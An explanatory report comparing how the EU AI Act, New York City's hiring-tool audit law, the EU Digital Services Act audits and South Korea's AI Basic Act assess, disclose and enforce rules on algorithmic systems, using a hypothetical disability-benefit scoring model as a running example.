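After finishing the assessment, the agency must send a completed questionnaire to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The EU's AI Office, part of the Commission, is responsible for designing the questionnaire template. The agency does not have to wait for a reply, and Article 27 does not require the authority to approve the assessment or comment on it. This is weaker than the prior consultation that the GDPR requires when a high risk remains. The FRIA covers first use,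 but the agency must update it if any of the six elements changes.

### What the public can find in the EU database

Under Article 71 of the Act, the Commission will run a database of high-risk systems. Most of the fields will be open to the public, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act registration obligations* (2025). The European Commission's *Article 49* requires registration before a system goes on the market or into service, so registration, unlike the British template, is a pre-launch disclosure duty.

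The vendor would register the benefit model first. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists what the vendor must enter, including the model's purpose, a basic description of its data and logic, the countries where it is available, a copy of the declaration of conformity and the electronic instructions for use. The agency would then register its own use and add summaries of its fundamental rights and data protection impact assessments. The agency could not lawfully use the model if it found that the vendor had not registered it.

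The instructions may be the most valuable part of the entry. If they include a 20% error rate for psychiatric claims, the claimant's lawyer could find the figure online and use it in an appeal. Neither the Canadian nor the British rules offer her such a figure. But the vendor decides whether such a breakdown is "appropriate", and it knows competitors and journalists will read the same page.

A public agency keeps its full FRIA and sends the authority the completed questionnaire. The public sees only a summary of the findings, written by the agency. Private deployers don't have to publish even a summary, because only public authorities, EU institutions and those acting on their behalf must register their use in the database. A bank, for example, must assess how its credit-scoring system affects people's rights and notify the authority, but the database won't include any of its findings.

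Providers that exempt their own systems under Article 6(3) also have to register them. The entry names the condition the provider relies on. The 2024 text also required a short summary of the provider's reasons, but a 2026 amendment deleted that requirement. Outsiders can still see, for example, that a company considers its summarising tool to perform a "narrow procedural task", and an authority could check these entries for doubtful claims.

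Police, migration, asylum and border systems go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. Even these authorities see less information there, because entries leave out some items. *Annex II*, published by the civil liberties group Statewatch, marks what is missing. The missing items include the description of the data and logic and the instructions for use from providers, and the summaries of both impact assessments from deployers.

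Some secrecy is reasonable, since a smuggler could learn from a detailed description of a border-screening tool. But the rule covers whole areas of government, whether or not publishing a particular fact would do any damage. Someone in Edward Bridges's position could not learn from the database that a police force had a facial recognition system, let alone read what the force thought about its effect on privacy. Critical infrastructure systems are registered nationally, not in the EU database.

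### Inspections, incident reports and fines

Each country appoints its own market surveillance authorities. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, financial supervisors normally cover banks and insurers, while data protection regulators or similarly independent bodies cover police, migration and the courts. The country can choose which authority covers the benefit model.

The authority has much better access than most external auditors. The provider must give it the full documentation and the training, validation and test data, by remote connection if necessary. To also get the source code, the authority must make a reasoned request, show that it needs the code to judge whether the system complies, and have either exhausted tests based on the data and documents or found them insufficient. For the benefit model, it might never need the code, because it could use the vendor's test data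 to compare error rates for psychiatric and physical claims.

Before the authority looks into a system, someone has to give it a reason, such as an incident report. Providers must report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. They generally have 15 days after learning of an incident to report it, and less time if someone has died. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, according to Hannes Snellman's copy of the rules.

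This system works better for an exploding battery than for a biased score, because one wrongful refusal looks like an ordinary mistake and the pattern appears only when someone compares hundreds of files. The agency would hear about successful appeals first, and would have to recognise them as a possible incident and tell the vendor. It is also unclear how often a wrongful refusal would break EU law, because the rules on disability benefits are largely national.

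Claimants can also prompt an inspection. The agency must tell them that it uses a high-risk system to help decide their cases. The woman with the score of 34 could then ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. If she suspects a breach, she can complain to the authority, which must take complaints into account in its work but does not have to resolve hers.

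The maximum fines are in Article 99, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*:

- €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a prohibited practice
- €15 million or 3% for breaching most of the duties of providers and deployers
- €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities or notified bodies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request

The limit is the higher of the two figures for a large company and the lower for a small or medium-sized one. If the benefit model's vendor were a small firm with a turnover of €20 million, it could pay at most €600,000 for skipping the conformity assessment. A large vendor with a turnover of €400 million could pay up to €15 million, because 3% of its turnover is only €12 million.

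The agency faces less risk of a penalty. The €15 million category covers the general duties of deployers in Article 26 but does not mention Article 27, so any penalty for skipping a FRIA depends on each country's own rules. Each country also decides how far to fine its own public bodies. In a country that chose not to fine them, the agency could launch the model without a FRIA and pay nothing. If the authority found that the scores put claimants' rights at risk, it could still require the vendor to correct the model or withdraw it from the market.

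## Compulsory independent audits in practice: New York hiring tools and large EU platforms, 2023 to 2026

Under the EU AI Act, the vendor of the benefit model can check its own work. Two other laws require companies to have their algorithms independently audited every year. New York City has required bias audits of hiring tools since July 2023. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires audits of the largest online platforms and search engines, which published their first reports in late 2024. Neither law covers welfare agencies, but few other laws have required audits of this kind for long enough to show what they achieve. Few New York employers have published an audit, while nearly every platform in the EU has, though the auditors avoided many of the hardest questions.

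### New York City's yearly bias audit

Local Law 144 applies to employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to screen job candidates, or employees seeking promotion, in the city. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists three duties:

- hire an independent auditor to test the tool for bias every year
- publish a summary of the latest audit on the company's website
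- tell candidates about the tool and which of their characteristics it assesses

Employers must give candidates this notice at least ten business days before using the tool, according to N'dure in *NYC Local Law 144*. Wright and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance* that employers do not have to offer an alternative selection process unless another law requires one, for example to accommodate a disability. DLA Piper therefore overstates candidates' rights when it describes a right to "opt out" by asking for another process.

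The law covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion people had reached. Two employers could therefore buy the same software and only one would need an audit. An employer that says it weighs the score equally with an interview can treat itself as exempt, and outsiders cannot easily check the claim.

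### How the impact ratio works

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate (the share of its applicants whom the tool selects) divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Here is an invented example for a tool that screened 612 people.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 400 | 200 | 50% | 1.00 |
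| Black | 200 | 84 | 42% | 0.84 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 12 | 4 | 33% | 0.67 |

Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. The third group's ratio is below 0.8, but selecting one more person from that group would have raised it to 0.83. Even if each of the 12 applicants had a 50% chance of selection, the tool would select four or fewer about one time in five, which would put the ratio below 0.8 by chance. For the 200 Black applicants, a ratio below 0.8 would occur by chance in only about one in 500 audits.

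The city's rules deal with this by letting auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, such as the 12 applicants here. That avoids publishing a nearly meaningless number, but it means some groups rarely get a result. Wright and colleagues found that employers had omitted 20% of impact ratios for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups.

Missing data can matter even for large groups, because many applicants do not state their race or sex. Suppose that another 50 people applied through the invented tool without giving their race, and that all 50 were Black. The impact ratio for Black applicants would fall from 0.84 to 0.67 if the tool rejected them all, and rise to 1.07 if it selected them all. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. It acknowledges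 that these assumptions are extreme. When it assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the others, the figure was 28%.

Some tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, even if the employer interviews only the top few. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median. The two rates are equal, so the impact ratio is 1.0. But if the employer interviews the top 100 and 80 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25.

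The law also requires results only for sex, race and ethnicity. According to earlier research cited by Gerchick and colleagues, industry lobbying helped keep disability, age and pregnancy out of the law.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer could publish a result of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although it might face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

### How many employers published an audit

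In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues asked 155 Cornell University students to search for audits and notices as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, or may have decided that theirs was exempt. Others may have put the report where the students could not find it. The students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice sent only to applicants. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one. When they contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

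The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that level. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer in New York had taken down a report with low ratios for two groups before the students began their search.

An employer can rationally withhold a bad audit. The fine for doing so is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. Publishing an impact ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants or a federal agency bring a discrimination case that costs the employer much more. The employers whose audits would be most useful to read therefore have a reason not to publish them.

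Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits and by November 2024 had found 116, in 44 reports. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of them use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. The gap is very large, but it overstates the number of missing audits because the law doesn't cover all such software.

In this larger sample, 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This conflicts less with the earlier figure of nine out of 386 than it appears to, because each audit contains many ratios and is counted if just one is low. The 53% figure suggests that employers and vendors disclose at least some unfavourable results.

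The reports often contained little information about the employer that posted them. The rules allow an auditor to pool data from several employers, so a company can rely on an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Auditors can use test data when there is too little real data, and they did so in 16% of the reports. Some auditors generated fake scores with a random-number function, and those scores could not show how the tool treats real people.

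It is unclear whether the law has made hiring tools fairer. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-ups for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers had overwritten the old report with the new one. Without version numbers, the researchers could not tell whether a change in the ratios came from a better tool or from different applicants.

### The city's enforcement

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints to enforce Local Law 144, although candidates who received no notice were unlikely to complain.

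In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies.

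These were potential problems, not proven violations, but judgement alone cannot explain so large a difference. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better routing of complaints, staff training and, where appropriate, interviews with companies and demonstrations of their tools.

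Enforcement may be getting tougher. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's briefing from November, describes larger budgets, more staff and a new research and analytics division at the department under Commissioner Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official. It names algorithmic decision-making as one of his early priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The department is also pursuing personalised pricing, hidden fees and hard-to-cancel subscriptions, so not all the new staff will be available for hiring audits. Separately, the New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

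### How the Digital Services Act audits work

The DSA's strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission designates these services and publishes the list. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), it added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT in August 2026, with ChatGPT designated as a search engine. If ChatGPT follows the same timetable as the platforms added in 2024, its first public audit should appear in 2027.

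Under Article 34, the company must assess its service each year for "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children, elections and fundamental rights. It must also do this before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Article 35 requires it to reduce the risks it finds.

Article 37 then requires an independent audit at least once a year, which the company arranges and pays for. The auditor examines the risk assessment and the company's compliance with most of its other duties under the DSA, from handling complaints to labelling advertisements. For each duty, the auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative one. Any opinion that is not fully positive must come with recommendations.

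The company publishes the risk assessment, the audit and an "audit implementation report" responding to the recommendations, but can remove sensitive information from the public versions. Because the Commission's list is public, anyone can see which reports are missing. Temu and the pornography site XNXX had not published their first audits by December 2025, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). Nobody can compile a similar list of missing audits in New York.

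### What the auditors concluded

KPMG, which has an interest in the subject because it audits platforms, including TikTok, compared the first two rounds of reports. The counts of overall opinions for 2024 are calculated from its percentages.

| | 2024 reports | 2025 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinion | 16 | 19 |
| Duties judged positive | 72% | 79% |
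| Duties judged positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Duties judged negative | 11% | 6% |

Compact's *From regulation to reality*, a magazine article on the first round of audits, counts 18 negative opinions out of 19. KPMG counts 16, probably because it treats two reports as having no overall opinion. In 2025 the pornography site Stripchat received the only fully positive opinion, Snapchat received a positive one with comments, and the auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion.

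Failing a single duty is generally enough to earn a platform a negative overall opinion, so such an opinion usually sounds worse than it is. The results for individual duties are more informative, although KPMG's percentages appear to leave out the duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. If an auditor stops judging a duty that a platform failed the year before, the share of negative opinions falls even if the platform has not improved.

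Some of the changes were probably real. Platforms added contact points and languages, and several stopped showing minors any advertisements. Negative opinions on manipulative design fell from about 26% to 5%. But negative opinions rose from 15% to 43% on the duty to tell people promptly what the platform has decided about content they reported and how to challenge the decision.

Wikipedia's results show how hard it is to compare years. It was the only service without a negative opinion in 2024 but had the highest share of negative opinions in 2025, although its auditor was the same. The auditor gave one opinion for each article of the DSA, and KPMG applied it to every duty within that article, which could make one failure look like several.

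Audit results can improve without risk assessments improving. Liberties, a civil liberties group, compared the platforms' own first and second assessments and found no meaningful progress in how they described and dealt with threats to elections and public debate. By 1 December 2026, a third round of reports was coming out. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) calls the documents lengthy and often hard to understand, and the outlet that published it built an AI search tool to help people read them.

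### Questions the auditors left open

The auditors' most serious omissions were in areas that the Commission was already investigating. In the first round, the accounting firm EY did not reach a conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties, including those on assessing risks, reducing them and protecting minors. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) quotes EY's reason that the Commission might hold "potentially significant contrary evidence". KPMG left out six of TikTok's duties.

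Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that lets auditors skip a duty because of an investigation. Auditors should normally say when they lack important evidence, but EY reported that Facebook had cooperated fully. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, suspects that the audit firms were worried about legal liability if the Commission later disagreed with them. Their industry group, the European Contact Group, had advised members to withhold conclusions in many such cases. As a result, the public got no independent opinion on the duties where there was most reason to suspect a problem.

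X, formerly Twitter, is the best-known exception. Its first auditor, FTI Consulting, did judge compliance with the duties under investigation and gave negative opinions on how X assessed and reduced risks. FTI found, for example, that X had not properly examined the influence of its recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what people see. X claimed to have a separate assessment of the risks from its use of data but never gave it to FTI.

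X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the Commission's unfinished investigation. It hired a different firm, BDO, for the second round. BDO belongs to the European Contact Group and gave no conclusion where the Commission was investigating. KPMG's count for 2025 contains no negative opinions on any of X's individual duties, which could be misread as a sign that X had fixed the problems.

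Albert does not show that X changed auditors for this reason, and companies may have good grounds for changing. But the case shows that a company can respond to a critical audit by hiring a different auditor. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules, but its investigation of X's risk management was still open.

Even when auditors judged the risk assessments, they mostly checked procedure. For YouTube, EY inspected the scoring criteria and the reasons given for each score, but Holznagel found no sign that EY made its own estimate of the risks. EY, KPMG and Deloitte also stated that they gave no opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the platforms' algorithms. KPMG reports that negative opinions on recommender systems fell to zero in 2025, but those opinions concern the duties to explain the main factors behind recommendations and to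 offer an option without profiling, and a platform could meet both duties even if its feed harms teenagers.

A similar audit of the benefit model would confirm that the agency had a risk assessment, that someone had approved it, and that each risk had a matching safeguard. But it might miss the model's higher error rate for psychiatric claimants.

### Proposed remedies

In both systems, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. New York requires the auditor to have no financial stake in the company or the result, but Gerchick and colleagues warn of "opinion shopping", in which a company looks for the auditor most likely to approve. A regulator could prevent this by assigning auditors and paying them from a levy on the audited companies, but neither New York nor the EU does so.

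Having a regulator assign auditors would not solve every problem. EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 DSA audits, so the regulator would have few experienced firms to choose from, and an assigned auditor could be just as afraid of contradicting the Commission. Forbidding companies to change auditors would be worse, because it would also protect auditors who are too close to the companies they audit. Some EU audit rules require companies to change auditors periodically for that reason.

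The Commission could deal with skipped duties more easily by stating that auditors must reach a conclusion even during an investigation. Albert notes that it had not formally addressed the issue by December 2025. A year later, it was collecting evidence for an evaluation of the whole law, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*. Critics can use that evaluation to ask for such a statement.

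Vague criteria are harder to fix. EY's contract with Facebook's owner, Meta, said that EY would not give opinions on how to interpret the law. EY therefore copied the text of the DSA as its audit criteria and used Meta's own definitions where the law was unclear. For instance, Meta defined "without undue delay" in handling complaints as 72 hours. The audit made that definition public, so others could object to it. But an auditor who accepts the client's reading of the law checks only whether the client follows that reading.

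Holznagel wants auditors to interpret the law themselves and explain their reasoning, even if they sometimes disagree with one another. FTI partly did this when it applied readability tests to X's terms and conditions. One objection is that a private firm should not decide what a vague law means. Guidance from the Commission would carry more authority, and KPMG also sees a need for it on the risk duties, but platforms will need audits every year while they wait for it.

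New York City prescribes a precise formula for auditing hiring tools but leaves auditors to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it (Cen and Alur, 2024, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*). Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring bias at the cut-off scores employers use, covering more groups and showing how far missing data could change the results. They also want auditors to have more access, for example through an interface that lets them test a model freely without seeing its confidential internal settings.

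The greatest weakness of New York's law is that employers can decide for themselves whether it covers them. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the regulator before using a tool, and that the regulator keep all audits in one public place. This would make the reports much easier to find, but an employer that considers itself exempt would still not register. A simpler test of coverage, such as whether the software scores or ranks applicants at all, would leave less to the employer's judgement, but it would also require audits of some tools that hardly affect anyone's chances of being hired.

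Auditors also have no agreed professional standard to follow. One New York auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when race or sex was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. In the EU, DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared audits of eight social media platforms and found large differences in how auditors documented the same duty concerning labels on influencers' paid posts.

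Licensing or accreditation could help by setting a minimum level of competence and giving someone the power to exclude bad auditors. The EU already requires similar approval for the notified bodies that check products before sale. Licensing would probably help more in New York, where it could stop auditors from presenting random numbers as evidence, than in the EU, where large accounting firms with established professional rules wrote most of the cautious reports. For those firms, a public inspector who reviewed a sample of their audits would be more useful, as the US has done for financial auditors since Enron.

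Because platforms do not choose or pay outside researchers, these researchers could examine what the hired auditors leave out. Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers a right to some platform data, and the EU has recently expanded the rules on access. But this right, like the audits, depends on the platforms' cooperation. In the first round of audits, the auditors of Facebook and TikTok declined to say whether the platforms were complying with part of Article 40.

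## South Korea's AI Basic Act, December 2024 to December 2026

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires companies to judge for themselves whether an AI system is high-impact before they offer it. They can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm that judgement. The Act requires no independent audit, and companies need only try to assess how a system could affect people's rights.

The National Assembly passed the Act on 26 December 2024, according to FPF's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* ("Framework Act" is another translation of the Act's title). The vote was 260 to one, with three abstentions (Lee Na-yeon, 2026, *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수*). The Act took effect on 22 January 2026 together with its enforcement decree, the regulation that fills in the details. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government summary, advises American companies to check their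 compliance before launch.

Much of the Act promotes industry. The official English version from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) has 17 articles on developing AI technology and the AI industry, and ten on ethics and trustworthiness. Among these ten, Article 32 covers very large models. The duties for systems that help make decisions about people are mostly in Articles 31 and 33 to 35.

### Which systems count as high-impact

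High-impact AI is a system that could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and that someone uses in an area listed in Article 2. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, an English translation, gives these areas:

- energy supply and the production of drinking water
- healthcare, and the development and use of medical devices
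- nuclear materials and facilities
- biometric analysis for criminal investigations and arrests
- judgements that significantly affect a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan assessments
- the main operations of transport systems
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as checking who qualifies for a public service
- the assessment of pupils up to the end of secondary school
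- other areas that the government adds by decree

Korea's list overlaps heavily with the EU's high-risk list, though it does not name courts, elections or university admissions. It applies according to how AI is used, so a car-parts maker that ranks job applicants with AI is in a listed area. The words "such as" leave the list's scope open to argument. In *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (2026), a newspaper column, the lawyer Lee Geun-woo calls the clause on hiring and loans the broadest, and thinks it could also cover staff appraisals, promotions and insurance underwriting.

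A system in a listed area still has to pass a second test. Under the ministry's guidelines, the company considers how far the risk extends, how severe it is, how often harm could occur, what a malfunction would do, and how much a person actually intervenes. Lee contrasts hiring software that corrects typing errors in CVs with hiring software that scores and ranks applicants, which in effect decides who is rejected.

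The company cannot avoid the rules just by having a human sign the decision. If staff simply copy the AI's ranking, Lee expects the company to struggle to show that the system has no serious effect. A screen with only an "approve" button might even count against the company, because it would suggest that the human check was a formality.

This treats human involvement more realistically than asking who signed the decision, but it is hard to apply. Canada's Directive covers a tool that supports a decision even if the officer barely looks at its output. A Korean company has to estimate how much the output influences staff, and it has an incentive to estimate low. It could count how often caseworkers disagree with the score. But if they almost never do, the model may be accurate or the caseworkers may be too busy to disagree, so someone would also have to recheck a sample of files.

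Lawyers and academics have complained about the definition of high-impact AI since the Act took effect. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, told a seminar in November 2026 that companies could not be sure whether the law covers setting insurance premiums, automated investing, or personnel decisions other than hiring (Kim Dong-won, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가*, 2026). "What is worse than strict regulation is unclear regulation," the law professor Choi Kyoungjin told Financial News (2026), giving the definition as the main example.

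### The review before launch

Article 33 requires a company to determine whether its system is high-impact before offering it. This duty is binding even if the system is not high-impact. Lee advises companies to record which systems they compared with which areas, and why they considered an effect minor, because otherwise they could not prove they had carried out a review.

A company that remains unsure can apply online for a formal confirmation from the ministry, submitting an overview of the product and the training data. The ministry instructs companies to reach their own conclusion first and apply only if they still need help. Asia Business Daily's *Generative and High-Impact AI Must Be Clearly Labeled as 'AI'* describes a 30-day procedure in the November 2025 draft of the decree. Lee warns that the ministry can extend the time for a reply, so a company should allow for a possible delay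 in its launch schedule.

Confirmation is useful, and New York employers have no such option, but the companies most likely to use it are those that want to comply. A company that expects an unwelcome answer can decide for itself and keep its reasons in its own files. In the EU, a provider that exempts its own system must at least register it.

### What the operator of a high-impact system must do

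The Act places duties on "AI business operators", meaning developers, who build AI and provide it to others, and businesses that use a developer's AI in their own products or services. Public bodies can also be developers, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. Users who only receive the product or service have no duties.

Article 34 requires the operator of a high-impact system to take five measures, which Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a law firm's briefing, summarises:

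- run a risk management plan
- prepare a way to explain the system's results
- protect users
- have people manage and supervise the system
- document these measures and keep the records for five years

The explanation should cover the main criteria behind a result and give an overview of the training data. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) calls the standard a "meaningful explanation".

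The operator must also post the main points of its risk and explanation plans on its website or at its premises, along with its user protection measures and the name and contact details of whoever supervises the system. It may leave out trade secrets. Naming the supervisor helps people with complaints know whom to contact. The EU database does not include the full risk plan either, but it includes the instructions for use, where a provider may have to state the system's accuracy. The Korean posting requirements do not include an error rate.

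Article 31 also requires operators to tell users in advance that a product or service runs on high-impact AI. They can do so in a contract, a manual, the terms of service or an on-screen message. They need not tell users if the use of AI is already obvious, or if they use the AI only for their own internal business. The same article requires labels on content that generative AI produces.

A company could meet all these duties by completing the paperwork well, even if its model performs badly. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), a critique by the US think tank ITIF, recommends replacing "box-ticking paperwork" with protocols that test whether a system achieves the law's intended outcomes. For the benefit model, such a test could compare error rates for psychiatric and physical claims, though this would help claimants only if someone also set a limit on the difference.

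### An impact assessment that companies should try to do

Under Article 35, an operator should try to assess how a product or service that uses high-impact AI will affect fundamental rights before offering it. Lawyers translate the provision differently. Cooley writes that operators "must also make efforts" to carry out an assessment, Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* has "shall endeavor", and Shin & Kim say that operators "may" do one. The differences matter little in practice, because a company that made a brief attempt and gave up could claim to have complied with any of the three.

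The decree sets out the items that an assessment should cover. These were among the main contents of the draft that the ministry published in November 2025 and opened for comment until 22 December, according to Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment*. On 22 January 2026, the ministry issued guidelines on how to carry out an assessment, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea*. The Act took effect that day, so a company with a system already on the market could not have followed the guidelines before launch.

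Companies cannot be fined for skipping the assessment. Shin & Kim mention corrective orders for breaches of the rules on high-impact AI, but they describe the assessment as optional for operators and list no separate sanction for skipping it. An order would also be hard to justify, because the ministry would have to show that the company had not tried to do one.

Instead, when state bodies choose products or services that use high-impact AI, the law requires them to give priority consideration to those that have had an impact assessment. This incentive could work well in the benefit example, where the state is the only customer, because a vendor that expects a competitor to submit an assessment has a commercial reason to write one. The incentive would be much weaker for a company that sells hiring software to private employers, who have no duty to prefer an assessed product.

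Article 35 also gives priority for having done an assessment, whatever its quality or findings. Suppose one vendor measures its model carefully, finds that it wrongly marks down psychiatric claimants four times as often as others, and reports this, while a competitor writes a reassuring ten-page assessment without measuring anything. Both get the same priority, and the first vendor's reported error rate may put the buyer off. A welfare agency could correct for this by asking every bidder for error rates by type of disability, but the Act does not require it to.

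Amendments that took effect on 21 July 2026 let companies obtain official confirmation that an AI product qualifies for priority in public procurement (Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) describes the draft rules). This procedure is separate from the similarly named confirmation of high-impact status under Article 33. If many products gain priority this way, an impact assessment may add little to a vendor's chances of winning a contract, which would further weaken the incentive to conduct one.

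### The bank that "provides" no AI

All these duties depend on whether a company provides AI, or a product or service based on it. Kang illustrated how much the word "provides" can matter with a hypothetical bank that builds its own model and uses it to decide who gets a loan. Because its customers receive loans and the model never leaves the bank, the bank could argue that it provides no AI, so it is neither a developer nor a business that uses someone else's AI in its services. It would then have no duty to review the model, manage its risks or tell applicants about it.

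Kang called it unrealistic to read the law as exempting such a bank. The Act names loan assessments as a high-impact use, which suggests lawmakers meant to include lenders. Shin & Kim also give loan screening as an example of a high-impact service. But a company could still plausibly argue that it is exempt. As the lawyer Lee Kwang-wook explains in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* (2026), a company does not become an operator merely by using AI for internal work, such as having staff summarise documents with a chatbot.

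Even a bank that accepts that it is an operator could claim the exception in Article 31 by arguing that it uses the model only for internal business. Applicants would then get no notice under the Act. Kang objects that people who do not know an AI assessed them cannot contest the result or seek a remedy. Korea's data protection law may give them some protection. Yang Seung-yeop of a state welfare research institute points out in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (2025) that it gives people rights to consent and to information about AI that uses their data.

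In October 2026 the Federation of Korean Industries, which represents large companies, submitted 19 proposals for changing the Act. It complained that AI for use only inside a company faces the same rules as AI for outside customers, according to *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (Park Dong-hae, 2026). Kang, by contrast, fears that the Act may miss some of the most important in-house tools.

Both concerns are reasonable, because "in-house" includes systems as different as a tool that summarises memos for staff and a credit model that affects thousands of people who have never heard of it. A better rule would depend on whether the system affects people outside the company or, for hiring and personnel tools, applicants and employees as well. This would exempt most office software from the high-impact rules but still cover the bank's credit model. Lee Hae-min, the lawmaker who proposed the term "high-impact AI",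 argued before the Act passed that the law should protect people affected by AI as well as its users (Asia Business Daily's *Rep. Lee Haemin, who proposed 'High-Impact AI', says "Regulation must be practical"*).

### The benefit model under the Act

The model that scores disability claims is in a listed area because a public body uses it to help decide who qualifies for a benefit. The effects are also serious, and caseworkers may follow the score nearly every time. The vendor would therefore struggle to argue that the model is not high-impact. It could point out that a caseworker signs each decision, but that argument would be weaker if the caseworker spent little time on the file.

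The vendor clearly provides AI, because it sells the model to the agency. As with the bank, the agency's position is less clear, because it provides claimants with a benefit.

| Article | The vendor | The welfare agency |
|---|---|---|
| 33: review | Must decide before the sale whether the model is high-impact | Has the same duty only if it counts as an operator |
| 34: safeguards | Must run risk and explanation plans, protect users, supervise the model and keep records | Has the same duties only if it counts as an operator |
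| 31: notice | Must tell its user, the agency | May argue that it need not tell claimants |
| 35: impact assessment | Should try to assess effects on rights | Must give priority to assessed products when buying |

On the narrowest reading of Article 31, notice goes only to the agency, which already knows it bought a scoring model, and the claimant with a score of 34 learns nothing. She could look for the summary of the vendor's plans and the name of the person who supervises the model, but only if she already knew that the model existed and who had made it.

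If the vendor did assess the model's effects on rights, it would have good reason to check whether psychiatric claimants receive equal treatment. The assessment is not on Shin & Kim's list of what operators must post, so the claimant might not see the findings. Canada's Directive would give her an individual explanation of her refusal and a published assessment of the model, and the EU Act would require the agency to tell her that it had used a high-risk system.

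Some of this may change, because the government is making separate rules for its own use of AI. Parliament has passed a Public AI Act, according to MLex's *South Korea enacts law to foster public-sector AI development, use*. In August 2026 the interior ministry announced plans for a "public AI impact assessment", according to Park Dong-hyun's *복지·세금도 AI가 24시간 상담* (2026). Whether the assessment helps claimants will depend on whether agencies must complete it, publish it and measure errors for each group. The broadcaster's summary of the plan does not settle any of these points.

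Article 2 of the Act names eligibility for public services, but the Act has no duties designed for welfare decisions. Welfare specialists had already noticed this gap, and Yang (2025), in *Significance, Contents, and Limitations of the Korean Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence*, wanted the decree to fill it. Yang writes that the Act contains nothing on particular fields such as social security, while the EU's law has at least some provisions on it. The claim about the Korean Act is slightly too strong, given Article 2.

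### Suspended fines, continuing duties

The Act's penalties are light even as written. The ministry can investigate a company and order it to correct a breach, but can fine it in only a few situations. Shin & Kim set out the sanctions as follows.

| Breach | Sanction |
|---|---|
| No advance notice to users (Article 31) | Fine of up to 30 million won |
| No label on AI-generated content (Article 31) | Corrective order |
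| No review of whether the system is high-impact (Article 33) | Corrective order |
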